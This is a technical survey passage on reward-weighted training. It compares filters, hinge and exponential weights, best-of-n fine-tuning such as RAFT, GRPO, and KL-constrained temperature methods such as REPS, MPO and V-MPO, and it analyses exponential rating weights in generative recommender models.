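A limit on the KL divergence leads to exponential weights, as in the derivation of AWR, while a limit on the largest single weight leads to a filter. If no weight may exceed 1/p times the average, the best weighting gives that maximum to the top fraction p of the samples and zero to the rest.

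The hinge is easy to use with advantages. With the threshold at the mean reward, it raises the mean reward by 1.25σ with an ESS fraction of 32%, while a filter with the same threshold raises it by 0.80σ with an ESS fraction of 50%. Unlike a filter, the hinge can give a single overestimated reward a large weight, though a smaller one than an exponential would.

These figures describe the weighted data, not the trained policy, which may explain why the humanoid results in CRR seem to contradict them. A robot dataset usually has one action per state, so a filter that drops 89% of the actions also drops 89% of the states, and the policy gets no examples of how to act in them. With capped exponential weights, actions that narrowly fail the filter still have some influence on the policy in those states.

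### Best-of-n training for language models

A language model can produce several answers to the same prompt, so a filter can keep the best answer to each prompt instead of applying one threshold to the whole dataset. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this method, called rejection sampling, as among the most widely used and least documented ways to train on preferences. OpenAI used it for WebGPT, and Meta used it for the Llama 2 chat models.

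In each round of *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the model writes K answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model scores them, and the model trains on the best answer to each prompt with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Only the ranking of the answers to each prompt matters, so the method has no reward temperature, and multiplying the reward by a positive constant has no effect. Each prompt contributes one answer, which serves the same purpose as a per-prompt baseline.

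Choosing the best of n answers changes the distribution less than keeping the top 1/n of all answers, because a mediocre answer can be chosen if the others in its group are worse. With Gaussian rewards, best-of-8 raises the mean reward by 1.42σ at a KL divergence of 1.20 nats from the original distribution, while keeping the top eighth of a large pool raises it by 1.65σ at 2.08 nats. Best-of-32 raises it by 2.07σ at 2.50 nats, so quadrupling n from 8 adds only 0.65σ. Dong and colleagues show more generally that if rewards span a range of width B, the expected best-of-n reward exceeds the mean by at most B√(ln n / 2).

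The starting model was LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on preferred answers from a dataset about helpful and harmless assistants. Its average reward was 0.77. Training with K = 8, 16 and 32 raised this to 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33. Generating more answers took longer, but even with K = 32 the whole run took about 7 hours, compared with 8.7 hours for the fastest run of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning method for language models at the time.

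PPO reached rewards of 2.08 and 2.16 with two settings of its KL penalty. It also damaged fluency more than RAFT did. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts good text better, was 4.16 and 4.47 for PPO and about 3.95 for RAFT. In a blind comparison on 100 prompts, people preferred RAFT with K = 32 on 66 prompts and PPO with the stronger penalty on 14, with 20 ties. The comparison is not quite even, because memory limits forced Dong and colleagues to train only a small set of added parameters with PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model.

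A filter's main weakness is its high KL divergence from the initial model. RAFT can limit this divergence by subtracting a penalty, before ranking, from the reward of any answer that has become more likely than it was under the initial model. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 kept the model closer to the initial model but lowered the final reward from 2.14 to 2.03.

### Binary rewards leave one number to choose

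When an answer is either right or wrong, filters, exponential weights and hinge-shaped weights differ only in how much weight they give the wrong answers. The table shows the effect when 10% of the answers are correct.

| Weights | Weight of a right answer relative to a wrong one | Correct share after weighting | ESS fraction | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.33 | 20 | 69% | 21% | 1.0 nats |
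| τ = 0.2 | 148 | 94% | 11% | 2.0 nats |
| Filter | no limit | 100% | 10% | 2.3 nats |

Going from τ = 0.2 to the filter barely reduces ESS and removes the last failures, so there is little reason to keep them if the checker is reliable. If it rejects many correct answers, keeping some weight on rejected answers lets the model still learn from the correct ones among them. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) derives the exact target of such a filter. Ordinary training on the accepted answers fits the model to its own original distribution, restricted to answers that pass. Correct answers keep their relative proportions, so the ideal result preserves the original model's variety among them.

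Prompts on which every answer fails need separate treatment. With a 10% success rate and four answers per prompt, this happens on 66% of prompts. A filter that keeps only correct answers drops these prompts. Exponential weights that sum to one within each prompt give all four wrong answers equal weight, so the model trains on these failures with as much total weight as on any other prompt. Keeping only the highest-scoring answer has the same flaw, because all the scores tie and a wrong answer is still kept.

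Easy prompts cause the reverse problem. If training keeps every correct answer, a prompt with 15 correct answers counts 15 times as much as a prompt with one. *Aletheia* (2026) trained models to judge code, and RAFT scored 51.2 with all the correct answers and 67.2 with at most five per prompt. The paper attributes the lower score to overfitting on easy examples.

### Filtering compared with policy gradients

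Filtering discards bad answers, so it doesn't directly train the model to avoid them. Policy gradient methods do this by giving below-average answers negative weights. The usual method for tasks with checkable answers is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and standardizes their rewards. If one of four answers is correct, it gets a weight of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If three are correct, they get 0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every weight is zero.

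Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on about 860,000 mathematics problems, sampling four answers per prompt from the current model. Their RAFT++ extends RAFT by reweighting answers to account for changes in the model since it wrote them, and by clipping those weights. The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of test problems.

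| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 and 0.8 points of GRPO, gaps too small to rank the two methods without error bars. It learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then the entropy of the RAFT++ model, a measure of how varied its answers are, had dropped much further than with GRPO, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model had stopped exploring. A change to the clipping that kept the entropy higher also improved the later results.

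Their ablations suggest that GRPO's standardization matters less than its exclusion of some prompts. For a plain policy gradient with rewards of 1 and −1, the largest improvement came from removing the prompts with only wrong answers. Subtracting the mean reward did not help by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation added little once the uninformative prompts were removed.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found a larger gap. GRPO beat carefully tuned rejection-sampling fine-tuning by 10.9 points on a selected set of prompts. It also led by 8.4 points on easy prompts and 9.2 on mixed ones, where both methods generated the same number of answers. Three rounds of sampling from the current model recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, so stale answers explain part of the gap but not most. The experiment covered one base model and one family of synthetic tasks, with three seeds per method.

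Filtering is still used because it is simple. *WHALE* (2026), which improves a tool-using agent's model together with the software around it, updates the model by ordinary likelihood training on the attempts a verifier accepted. But if the verifier accepts only 5% of attempts, 20 attempts yield one training example, while GRPO can learn from all 20 as long as at least one succeeds.

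## Relative entropy policy search and its successors: temperature set by a divergence limit

The effect of a temperature depends on the spread of the rewards, so some methods have the user set a limit, in nats, on the KL divergence of the weighted data from the original data. The algorithm then solves for the temperature at which the divergence equals that limit.

### Relative entropy policy search

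Peters, Mülling and Altün (2010), in *Relative Entropy Policy Search*, wanted robots to improve from limited experience without forgetting most of it. A policy that jumps to the best action seen so far stops exploring and often settles on a poor solution. Relative entropy policy search (REPS) instead maximizes the expected reward under a limit ε on the KL divergence between the new distribution of states and actions and the recorded one. As in AWR, the solution has exponential weights. REPS finds their temperature by minimizing the dual function

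g(τ) = τε + τ log( (1/n) Σ exp(rᵢ/τ) ).

Peters and colleagues write the temperature as η, which other papers use for its inverse. In their full method, the reward r also includes the change in a value function from one state to the next, and REPS minimizes g over the value function's parameters as well as the temperature. This one optimization gives both the temperature and a baseline for each state. A single answer to a prompt has no next state, and τ is the only unknown.

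The dual function is an upper bound. At any temperature τ, no reweighting that stays within the limit can have a mean reward above g(τ), and the lowest of these bounds is the best mean reward the limit allows. The slope of g shows why minimizing it gives the right temperature:

g′(τ) = ε − KL(τ),

where KL(τ) is the divergence of the weights at temperature τ from equal weights. If the weights are too sharp, KL(τ) exceeds ε, the slope is negative and the minimizer raises τ. If they are too gentle, it lowers τ. It stops where the divergence equals the limit.

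The table shows this for the four answers from the first section, which have rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, with a divergence limit of 0.1 nats.

| Temperature | KL from equal weights | g(τ) | Weighted mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.780 | 0.866 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.741 | 0.701 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.809 | 0.642 |

The minimum is at τ ≈ 0.75, where the effective sample size is 3.4. Scoring the same answers out of ten instead of one would raise the temperature to 7.5 and leave the weights unchanged. Adding a constant to every reward changes neither the temperature nor the weights.

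REPS learned faster than two kinds of policy gradient on three small test problems, averaged over 150 runs, and beat SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method, on a task where a car must climb a hill. Peters and colleagues also used it to choose among strokes for a simulated table tennis robot. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, REPS could converge prematurely at about 39%, while with a better starting policy it reached up to 59%. The results still depended on good initial data, even though REPS limits each step.

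### The temperature for Gaussian rewards

If the rewards are Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation σ, the dual function becomes

g(τ) = m + τε + σ²/(2τ).

Setting the slope of the dual to zero gives τ = σ/√(2ε). The sharpness ησ is then √(2ε), so the limit alone determines the ESS fraction, exp(−2ε), and the gain in mean reward in units of σ, √(2ε).

| KL limit (nats) | Temperature | Gain in mean reward | ESS fraction |
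|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.1σ | 0.14σ | 98% |
| 0.1 | 2.2σ | 0.45σ | 82% |
| 0.5 | σ | 1σ | 37% |
| 1 | 0.71σ | 1.41σ | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5σ | 2σ | 1.8% |

Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 nats slightly more than doubles the gain, which grows with the square root of the limit, but cuts the effective sample size from 82% to 37%.

### When the batch is too small for the limit

If ε is larger than ln n, the maximum KL divergence of n weights from equal weights, the slope ε − KL(τ) is positive at every temperature. Minimization then drives τ toward zero, and one example ends up with all the weight. A user who loosens the limit too far can therefore get greedy weighting unintentionally.

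The temperature is already too low before this point. A small batch lacks the rare high rewards that a large dataset would contain, so its weights must be sharper to reach the same divergence. The next table compares the Gaussian formula with the solution for eight rewards at evenly spaced Gaussian quantiles.

| KL limit (nats) | Temperature from the formula | Temperature for eight answers | Share of the best answer |
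|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | σ | 0.82σ | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.58σ | 0.32σ | 84% |
| 2.1 | 0.49σ | 0 | 100% |

Peters and colleagues warn that a very large ε can destroy the policy, and that the right value depends on the problem and the number of samples. The ln n bound explains at least part of that dependence.

Ties lower the ceiling further. If k of the n examples share the highest reward, the divergence cannot exceed ln(n/k). With binary rewards, the ceiling falls from 2.3 nats when 10% of the answers are correct to 0.105 when 90% are. A limit of 0.2 nats can give moderate weights early in training, but once about 82% of the answers are correct, the ceiling drops below the limit and the method gives all the weight to correct answers.

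A program needs a lower bound on the temperature for the same reason. Without one, the exponentials overflow as τ approaches zero. Gradient descent on τ can also step past zero, and a negative temperature gives the largest weights to the worst examples.

### MPO: one temperature for many states

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) adapted the idea to neural networks and a critic. Its method, MPO, samples several actions from the current policy for each state in a replay buffer, scores them with the critic and weights them by exp(Q/τ). It then trains the policy on these actions by weighted likelihood.

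They first wrote the problem with a penalty on the KL divergence, and replaced the penalty with a hard limit because reward and KL are on an arbitrary relative scale, which makes a penalty coefficient hard to choose. The resulting dual function is

g(τ) = τε + τ · (average over states of log(average over actions of exp(Q/τ))).

REPS limits the joint distribution of states and actions, whereas MPO leaves the states as they are in the buffer and changes only the actions. MPO can also weight untried actions, because its critic can score any action. Using more actions per state therefore takes more computation but no extra time on the robot. The number of actions per state is also the n in the ln n bound.

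All states share one temperature, and the limit applies to the average divergence across states. Suppose the action matters in only 10% of states, where the values have a standard deviation of 1, and all actions are equally good elsewhere. With a limit of 0.1 nats and many actions per state, the solution is τ ≈ 0.71. The divergence is then 1 nat in the states where the action matters, and the weights stay equal in the others. Solving for a separate temperature in each state would produce a divergence of 0.1 nats in all of them. In the states where the action doesn't matter, this would amplify the critic's errors, just as standardizing rewards within each prompt amplifies scoring noise.

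The first KL limit sets the temperature, and a second bounds the change in the policy network's output. Without the second limit, the network could overfit the sampled actions and move further than the weights warrant.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues used the same optimization settings on every task, apart from the number of samples collected between updates, and the tasks included a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom. This is reasonable evidence that a KL limit transfers between tasks better than a temperature does, though other parts of the algorithm may also have contributed to the result.

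Later methods kept the dual. *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration* (2018) uses it because the temperature keeps the policy's solutions diverse but is difficult to tune by hand. *SPO* (2024), which combines policy training with planning, applies the same dual to advantages and sets ε rather than the temperature because ε is less sensitive to the scale of the reward. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) gives each of several rewards its own temperature, found from its own dual function, so training can combine rewards such as speed and energy use without first converting them to a common unit.

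### V-MPO: only the better half of the advantages

*V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki et al., 2019) replaces MPO's critic with a value network V(s) and estimates advantages from what happened after the recorded actions. Each state has only one action, so V-MPO normalizes the weights over the batch. It adds g(τ) to the training loss and takes one gradient step on the temperature τ at each update instead of solving for it exactly, so the temperature lags behind its best value. Song and colleagues let the temperature change because its best value shifts during training.

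They also drop the lower half of the advantages in each batch and report that this improves learning substantially. They justify this formally by arguing that the derivation allows any transformation of the advantages that preserves their ranking. The dual function must then also average over only the remaining examples.

For Gaussian advantages in a large batch with a limit of 0.1 nats, the difference is considerable:

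| Examples used | Temperature | Gain in mean advantage | ESS as a share of the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.2σ | 0.45σ | 82% |
| Better half, equal weights | none | 0.80σ | 50% |
| Better half, exponential weights | 1.5σ | 1.09σ | 40% |

Most of the extra gain comes from V-MPO's filter, which makes the method much more selective than its stated limit of 0.1 nats suggests. That limit applies only within the better half of the batch, and discarding the other half adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, so the weights diverge from the full batch by about 0.79 nats.

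At an ESS of 40%, exponential weights on the whole batch would gain 0.96σ, and the optimal hinge-shaped weights from the previous section would gain about 1.10σ. V-MPO's combination comes close to that optimum. Computing the temperature on the whole batch but the weights on the better half would give a τ of 2.2σ and a divergence within that half of only 0.04 nats instead of 0.1.

V-MPO surpassed earlier published scores when a single agent learned all the games in the Atari-57 benchmark or all the tasks in the DMLab-30 benchmark, without automated tuning of its settings during training. Song and colleagues contrast this with earlier attempts to train neural networks with REPS, which performed very poorly and often got stuck in local optima. Unlike REPS, V-MPO adds a second KL limit, on the policy, and uses only the top advantages, so its success does not show that solving for the temperature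 is enough.

### Targeting the effective sample size or the largest weight

A user who cares mainly about gradient noise can set the ESS directly. Sequential Monte Carlo methods, which move weighted samples in stages from an easy distribution to a hard one, often do this through adaptive tempering. At each stage, they choose the temperature that brings the ESS down to a set fraction of the number of samples, such as half.

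For reward weights, the ESS never rises as τ falls, so bisection can find the temperature by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half that contains the target ESS. For the four answers above, a target ESS of 2 gives τ ≈ 0.23. An ESS target can also be unreachable, as in the ln n problem. In a group of eight answers, a target of 10% means an ESS of 0.8, which is below the minimum of 1, so the search again drives τ toward zero.

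Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, limit the largest weight instead. They use exponential weights, scaled to average 1, to distribute learning over the tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) within a response. For each response, they choose the smallest temperature τ ≥ 1 that keeps every weight at or below a cap λ. If τ = 1 doesn't satisfy the cap, they double τ until it does, then bisect the last interval 40 times. A suitable τ exists for any cap above 1 because the weights approach 1 as τ grows.

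Starting from 1 also means the search can only soften the weights, so it cannot drive τ to zero. In the experiments, Hu and colleagues first standardized the scores and required each weight to be at least 1/λ. On Qwen3-14B, a cap of 4 did better than caps of 2 and 8 on all four evaluation metrics.

The rules differ most when a batch contains an outlier. In the next table, every rule gives τ = σ on 256 Gaussian rewards, because each rule's setting was computed from the weights at that temperature. The last two columns show the results after one reward is raised to 6σ above the mean.

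| Rule | Setting | Temperature with the outlier | Outlier's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | τ = σ | σ | 49% |
| KL limit | 0.47 nats | 1.6σ | 12% |
| Target ESS | 104 of 256 | 1.9σ | 7% |
| Largest weight | 4.3% of the total | 2.4σ | 4.3% |

A fixed temperature gives half the batch's weight to one example. Solving for τ prevents this, and capping the largest weight is the strictest rule for doing so. However, the higher temperature also shrinks the differences among the other weights. At τ = 2.4σ, an answer one standard deviation above average gets 1.5 times the average answer's weight, compared with 2.7 times at τ = σ. Weight clipping would reduce only the outlier's weight, so it is the better choice if the extreme reward is probably a scoring error.

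### What solving for the temperature gains over fixing it

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) argued in *ACTIVE* that weighted regression keeps a policy too close to the data when most of the data is poor. Their policy maximizes the critic's value for the policy's own actions plus β times a weighted log-likelihood of the recorded actions. The user sets a floor on the average log-likelihood of the recorded actions, and the algorithm raises β when the average falls below the floor and lowers it otherwise. They tested this adaptive constraint on the D4RL datasets.

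This applies the same dual logic to a different quantity, since β sets how strongly the policy imitates rather than how uneven the weights are. Chen and colleagues divide the weights by their batch mean to keep the two effects separate. In the version built on IQL, they still choose the exponent's inverse temperature by hand, with values from 0.3 to 10.

On nine locomotion datasets, that version averaged 83.1, compared with 76.5 for their reproduction of IQL. The score also reflects a second change, an ensemble of value networks that makes the critic more cautious. In their ablation, the ensemble accounts for most of the improvement in the Ant Maze tasks, while the adaptive β helps mainly on low-quality locomotion data. They switched off the adaptive β for the Kitchen tasks.

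The ablation compares adaptive β with ordinary weighted regression, so the gain may come as much from following the critic's gradient as from adapting β. Park and colleagues also found following the critic's gradient helpful. The floor needs tuning as well. Chen and colleagues set it separately for each dataset, at values from −11 to 1.75, after first training without it to measure the usual log-likelihood.

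Peng and colleagues found that a constant temperature works well in AWR, probably in part because they cap the weights at 20. For Gaussian advantages with standard deviation σ, the capped weights give a distribution that diverges from the data by 0.5 to 0.9 nats at every temperature τ from σ down to nearly zero. The cap therefore limits divergence much as a KL limit would, so a poorly chosen or outdated constant does little harm as long as it is low enough. If τ is far above σ, the weights are nearly equal and the cap has no effect.

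A constant temperature that works throughout one task may still fail on the next, as the 20-fold range of IQL's temperatures suggests. A KL limit removes the part of that range that comes from reward units, but the user still has to set ε to choose how selective training should be on a given dataset.

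## Exponential reward weights in recommendation models: a temperature sweep

Instead of solving for a temperature, one can train at several temperatures and keep the best. Chidambaram, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robust Post-Training for Generative Recommenders* for models that recommend films and books. They weighted each recorded choice by exp(r/τ), where r is the user's rating and τ is the temperature (λ in the paper), with no baseline, cap or normalization. On three public datasets, performance was best at a temperature of about 0.5 to 1.0 and fell on either side.

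### Why recommendation suits reward weighting

A generative recommender predicts the next item a user will choose from the list of earlier choices, much as a language model predicts the next word. Plain imitation gives the same weight to an accidental click as to a favorite film. Other reinforcement learning methods are difficult to use to correct this. Users rate only a tiny part of the catalog, so a reward model must estimate the rest, and importance sampling needs the probability that the old recommender showed each item, which is usually unknown. Weighted likelihood training needs neither a reward model nor these probabilities.

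Others had already used such weights in recommendation. *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems* (Liang and Vlassis, 2022) derives the same exponential weights by maximizing the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the old recommender. *GenRec* (2026), Netflix's recommendation ranker built on a language model, also weights its loss by reward, combining several reward signals.

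Chidambaram and colleagues started from HSTU, a transformer-based recommender that they had pretrained on each dataset, and fine-tuned it with reward weights.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions per user | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 166 | 1,530 |
| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 26,744 | 144 | 40,667 |
| Amazon Books | 811,227 | 695,762 | 14 | 424,271 |
| Netflix (private) | millions | thousands | tens | thousands |

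### Gains over imitation and linear weights

The main metric is NDCG@10, which depends on where the model ranks the item the user chose next. The score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.29 for tenth and 0 for anything lower. The table compares plain imitation, linear weights (the rating itself) and exponential weights.

| Dataset | Imitation | Linear weights | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
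| MovieLens 1M | 0.1304 | 0.1437 (+10.2%) | 0.1465 (+12.3%) |
| MovieLens 20M | 0.1753 | 0.1847 (+5.4%) | 0.1912 (+9.1%) |
| Amazon Books | 0.0328 | 0.0349 (+6.4%) | 0.0356 (+8.5%) |

Most of the improvement over imitation comes from using the ratings at all. Exponential weights score only 1.9%, 3.5% and 2.0% higher than linear ones. On MovieLens 1M, the model ranked the chosen item in its top ten in 368 of the 1,530 test cases with imitation, 399 with linear weights and 415 with exponential weights. The tables have no error bars, and a lead of 16 cases could be partly chance. Exponential weights also have a temperature to tune, and if Chidambaram and colleagues chose the reported temperature on the test cases, that choice would account for some of the lead.

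On the Netflix data, exponential weights scored 106% higher than linear ones. Linear weights may have done unusually badly there, but this can't be checked because the paper gives no imitation score for this dataset. For the same reason, the 106% can't be compared with the gains over imitation in the table.

Chidambaram and colleagues also trained with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. The reward model used for both predicted ratings little better than an item's average rating did, and much worse on two of the public datasets. On the three public datasets, NDCG@10 fell by 34% to 77% with PPO and by 89% to 98% with DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues attribute this to the models exploiting errors in the reward model. Either PPO or DPO did get the highest score from the reward model on each dataset, but DPO got the lowest on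 MovieLens 1M, so its collapse there must have another cause.

### What one star is worth

If the training used raw ratings, as the formula suggests, a five-star choice has e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a four-star choice at τ = 1 and 7.4 times the weight at τ = 0.5. The ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.1 stars on MovieLens 1M and Amazon Books and 1.0 on MovieLens 20M, judging by the error from always predicting the average rating. The best sharpness ησ was therefore between about 1 and 2.

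For Gaussian rewards, a sharpness of 2 would leave an ESS of 1.8%. The ESS is higher for star ratings because many of them share the maximum value. The next table assumes that 22% of ratings are five stars, 35% four, 26% three, 11% two and 6% one, which gives about the same spread as in MovieLens 1M.

| Weights | Five stars relative to four | Five stars relative to one | Five-star share of the weight | ESS fraction |
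|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.25 | 5 | 31% | 91% |
| τ = 2 | 1.6 | 7.4 | 39% | 80% |
| τ = 1 | 2.7 | 55 | 56% | 56% |
| τ = 0.5 | 7.4 | 2,981 | 81% | 33% |
| τ near 0 | no limit | no limit | 100% | 22% |

As with binary rewards, the ESS never falls below the share of top-rated examples, here the five-star choices. Linear weights are about as uneven as exponential weights at a temperature between 2.5 and 4.5. Their lower scores are therefore consistent with the sweep's results at higher temperatures, and the comparison doesn't show that the exponential shape itself matters.

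Chidambaram and colleagues prefer exponential weights partly because linear ones mix quality with popularity. A perfectly fitted model with linear weights recommends each item in proportion to its reward times how often users chose it. Exponential weights also multiply popularity, but at a low enough temperature, differences in reward can outweigh it. At τ = 1, an item needs a rating 2.3 stars higher to be recommended as often as one that is ten times as popular, and at τ = 0.5 it needs 1.15 stars. Popularity still has a strong influence at the best temperatures.

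### A noise bound that does not predict the peak

Chidambaram and colleagues explain the peak as a tradeoff. Gentle weights ignore the ratings, and sharp weights follow the errors in them. They support this with two theorems about a model fitted perfectly to noisy rewards. Suppose each observed reward is the true reward plus independent noise with a mean of zero and a typical size ν (formally, the noise is ν-sub-Gaussian, so large errors are at most as likely as under a Gaussian with standard deviation ν). With M items in the catalog, the probability is at least 1 − δ that no item's error exceeds

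ε = ν√(2 ln(2M/δ)).

For a given user history, their first theorem limits the loss relative to the old recommender, measured in true reward, to 2ε. Their second theorem assumes that true rewards lie between 0 and R, and limits the loss to

R(exp(2ε/τ) − 1).

The proof of the temperature-dependent bound starts from the fact that noise of at most ε multiplies each weight by a factor between exp(−ε/τ) and exp(ε/τ). The sum of the weights changes by a factor in the same range, so each item's probability changes by a factor between exp(−2ε/τ) and exp(2ε/τ). Multiplying the largest possible relative change in probability by the largest reward gives the bound.

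The bound shrinks steadily as τ grows and reaches zero when the weights are equal, so the bound alone is lowest for plain imitation and does not predict a peak. The proof uses the fact that noise-free exponential weights never do worse than the old recommender, but counts their gain as zero. To show a tradeoff, the analysis must also include that gain.

Keeping the gain doesn't fix the prediction, because the noise term is too large. For MovieLens 1M, with δ = 0.05 and ratings that vary by ν = 0.5 stars, ε is 2.44. The first theorem then allows a loss of 4.9 stars, although the largest possible loss is 4, and the second allows about 650 stars at τ = 1. For gentle weights, the gain is about σ²/τ, or 1.2/τ, while the noise term is about 2Rε/τ, or 24/τ. The noise term exceeds the gain at every temperature, so imitation is still the best choice under this fuller bound.

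The theorem requires a temperature of about 51 to guarantee a loss of at most half a star. At that temperature, one extra star raises the weight by 2%. The best temperatures in the sweep were 50 to 100 times lower. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical limit can be very loose, and they recommend tuning the temperature on validation data. They also correctly emphasize that the bound grows slowly with the size of the catalog. Amazon Books has 188 times as many items as MovieLens 1M, but its ε is only 20% larger. However, the bound is too large to be useful on either catalog.

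### How sharp weights select lucky ratings

A rating reflects partly the user's opinion and partly chance, and a weight computed from it cannot separate the two. Suppose a user would on average give each of two films four stars, but happens to give one five and the other three. The film rated five gets 1.7 times the weight of the other with linear weights, 7.4 times with exponential weights at τ = 1, and 55 times at τ = 0.5.

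On average, the highest ratings in a dataset overstate true quality because noise helped raise them. Suppose true quality is Gaussian with standard deviation q and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ν. Exponential weighting then raises the mean observed rating by (q² + ν²)/τ, of which q²/τ is a rise in quality and ν²/τ is noise. The noise term doubles each time the temperature halves. Noise also lowers the ESS fraction from exp(−q²/τ²) to exp(−(q² + ν²)/τ²). If half of the variance in ratings is noise, weighting at a given ESS raises true quality by only 71% as much as it would without noise.

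This alone doesn't make sharp weights worse than gentle ones, because the average quality of the weighted examples still rises as τ falls. If all items have equally noisy ratings and the data are plentiful, noise doesn't bias the trained model, because it multiplies every item's average weight by the same factor, exp(ν²/2τ²), which cancels when the model's probabilities are normalized.

The bias appears when some items have noisier ratings than others, just as exponential weights on observed payoffs favored the lever with the random payoff. Suppose half the viewers give one film five stars and the other half give it one, for reasons their histories don't reveal, while another film always gets four. The divisive film averages only three stars.

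| Weights | Average weight of the divisive film relative to the four-star film |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.75 |
| τ = 2 | 0.94 |
| τ = 1 | 1.38 |
| τ = 0.5 | 3.70 |

Linear weights rank the two films correctly because zero-mean noise averages out. In this respect linear weighting is more robust than exponential weighting, although Chidambaram and colleagues describe it as not robust to noisy rewards. But linear weighting barely distinguishes good items from mediocre ones. Gentle exponential weights share both properties.

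Sharp weights also leave less data to learn from, which can produce a peak even if the ratings have no noise. In the star example, going from τ = 1 to the greedy limit cuts the ESS fraction from 56% to 22% and removes every choice that earned four stars, though those choices still carry information about a user's taste. Over 30 passes through MovieLens 1M, the model could easily overfit what remains. The sweep can't separate this effect from the selection of lucky ratings, since both get worse as τ falls. Chidambaram and colleagues found the same shape whether they used the best training epoch or the last one, so stopping earlier would not have removed the peak.

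### Testing only on highly rated items

The evaluation counts only test cases in which the user rated the next item 4.5 or higher. Chidambaram and colleagues chose this rule to measure how well each method finds items that users would like. The rule favors reward weighting, because imitation learns to predict every choice, including those that users later rated badly. If each user contributed one held-out item, the rule kept 25% of the cases on MovieLens 1M, 29% on MovieLens 20M and 52% on Amazon Books.

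Given a user's history, the test items follow the distribution of recorded choices that received high ratings. Filtered imitation on ratings of 4.5 or higher fits exactly this distribution. With unlimited data and tastes that didn't change over time, no other weighting could do better on this test. On a scale of whole stars, filtered imitation is also the limit of exponential weights as τ approaches zero. The decline at low temperatures must therefore come mainly from limited data or from the optimization.

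The test also can't detect the harm that the theorems describe, because the theorems concern true rewards and the test uses observed ratings. If a viewer gives a divisive film five stars by luck, the test counts a prediction of that film as a success. Detecting the bias toward such films would require repeated ratings, or a live experiment that measured satisfaction with the recommended items.

### When a baseline cancels

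Chidambaram and colleagues argue that their method needs no baseline. Let μ(y | x) be the probability that a user with history x chose item y in the data. The ideal solution is

π*(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all items. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the rewards multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(−b(x)/τ), so it cancels. They conclude that training needs only rewards and no value network, which removes a source of error.

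This is correct for the ideal solution, but their training loss leaves out Z(x). Averaged over the data, and apart from a constant, that loss equals

Σ d(x) Z(x) KL(π*(· | x) ‖ π(· | x)),

where the sum runs over histories and d(x) is how often each one occurs. A baseline leaves π* unchanged but still multiplies Z(x), so it changes how much each history counts. This makes no difference to a model that can match π* for every history, because every KL divergence is then zero. A recommender uses the same parameters for all histories and sees most of them only once. It has to compromise, and it fits the histories with a large Z(x) more closely.

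Without a baseline, users who rate generously count more than strict users with the same taste, just as easy prompts count more than hard ones. On MovieLens 1M, predicting each rating from the user's own past average instead of the overall average reduces the mean squared error from 1.24 to 1.08. Differences between users therefore account for roughly 13% of the variance, or a standard deviation of 0.4 stars. A user one standard deviation more generous than average gets 2.2 times the weight of a user one standard deviation below average at τ = 1, and 5 times at τ = 0.5. Lowering the temperature in the sweep therefore shifted training toward generous users as well as sharpening the preferences among each user's choices.

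The test is unlikely to show any harm from this shift. Strict users rarely give 4.5 stars or more, so they contribute little training weight and few test cases. A baseline might lower the reported scores while improving recommendations for strict users.

Peng and colleagues, by contrast, call the baseline a crucial part of AWR. Removing it was among the most harmful changes in their ablation, although the weight cap of 20 may have exaggerated the damage. The results are compatible because the baseline's effect depends on how much the average reward varies between contexts relative to the temperature. In AWR's robot tasks, the temperature is 0.05, and returns can differ by hundreds between a running robot and a falling one. On MovieLens 1M, the temperatures are 0.5 to 1, and typical users' average ratings differ by less than one star.

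Subtracting a baseline from the reward also keeps the weights from becoming too large when rewards are high or τ is low. Without one, a five-star rating has a weight of about 22,000 at τ = 0.5, and at τ = 0.05 its weight would be too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic. Liang and Vlassis subtract a baseline for this reason, though they note that the ideal solution doesn't depend on it. Subtracting the highest possible reward for each context keeps every weight at or below 1. They prefer to subtract the average reward for each context, because the loss then gives a lower bound on the improvement over the old recommender.

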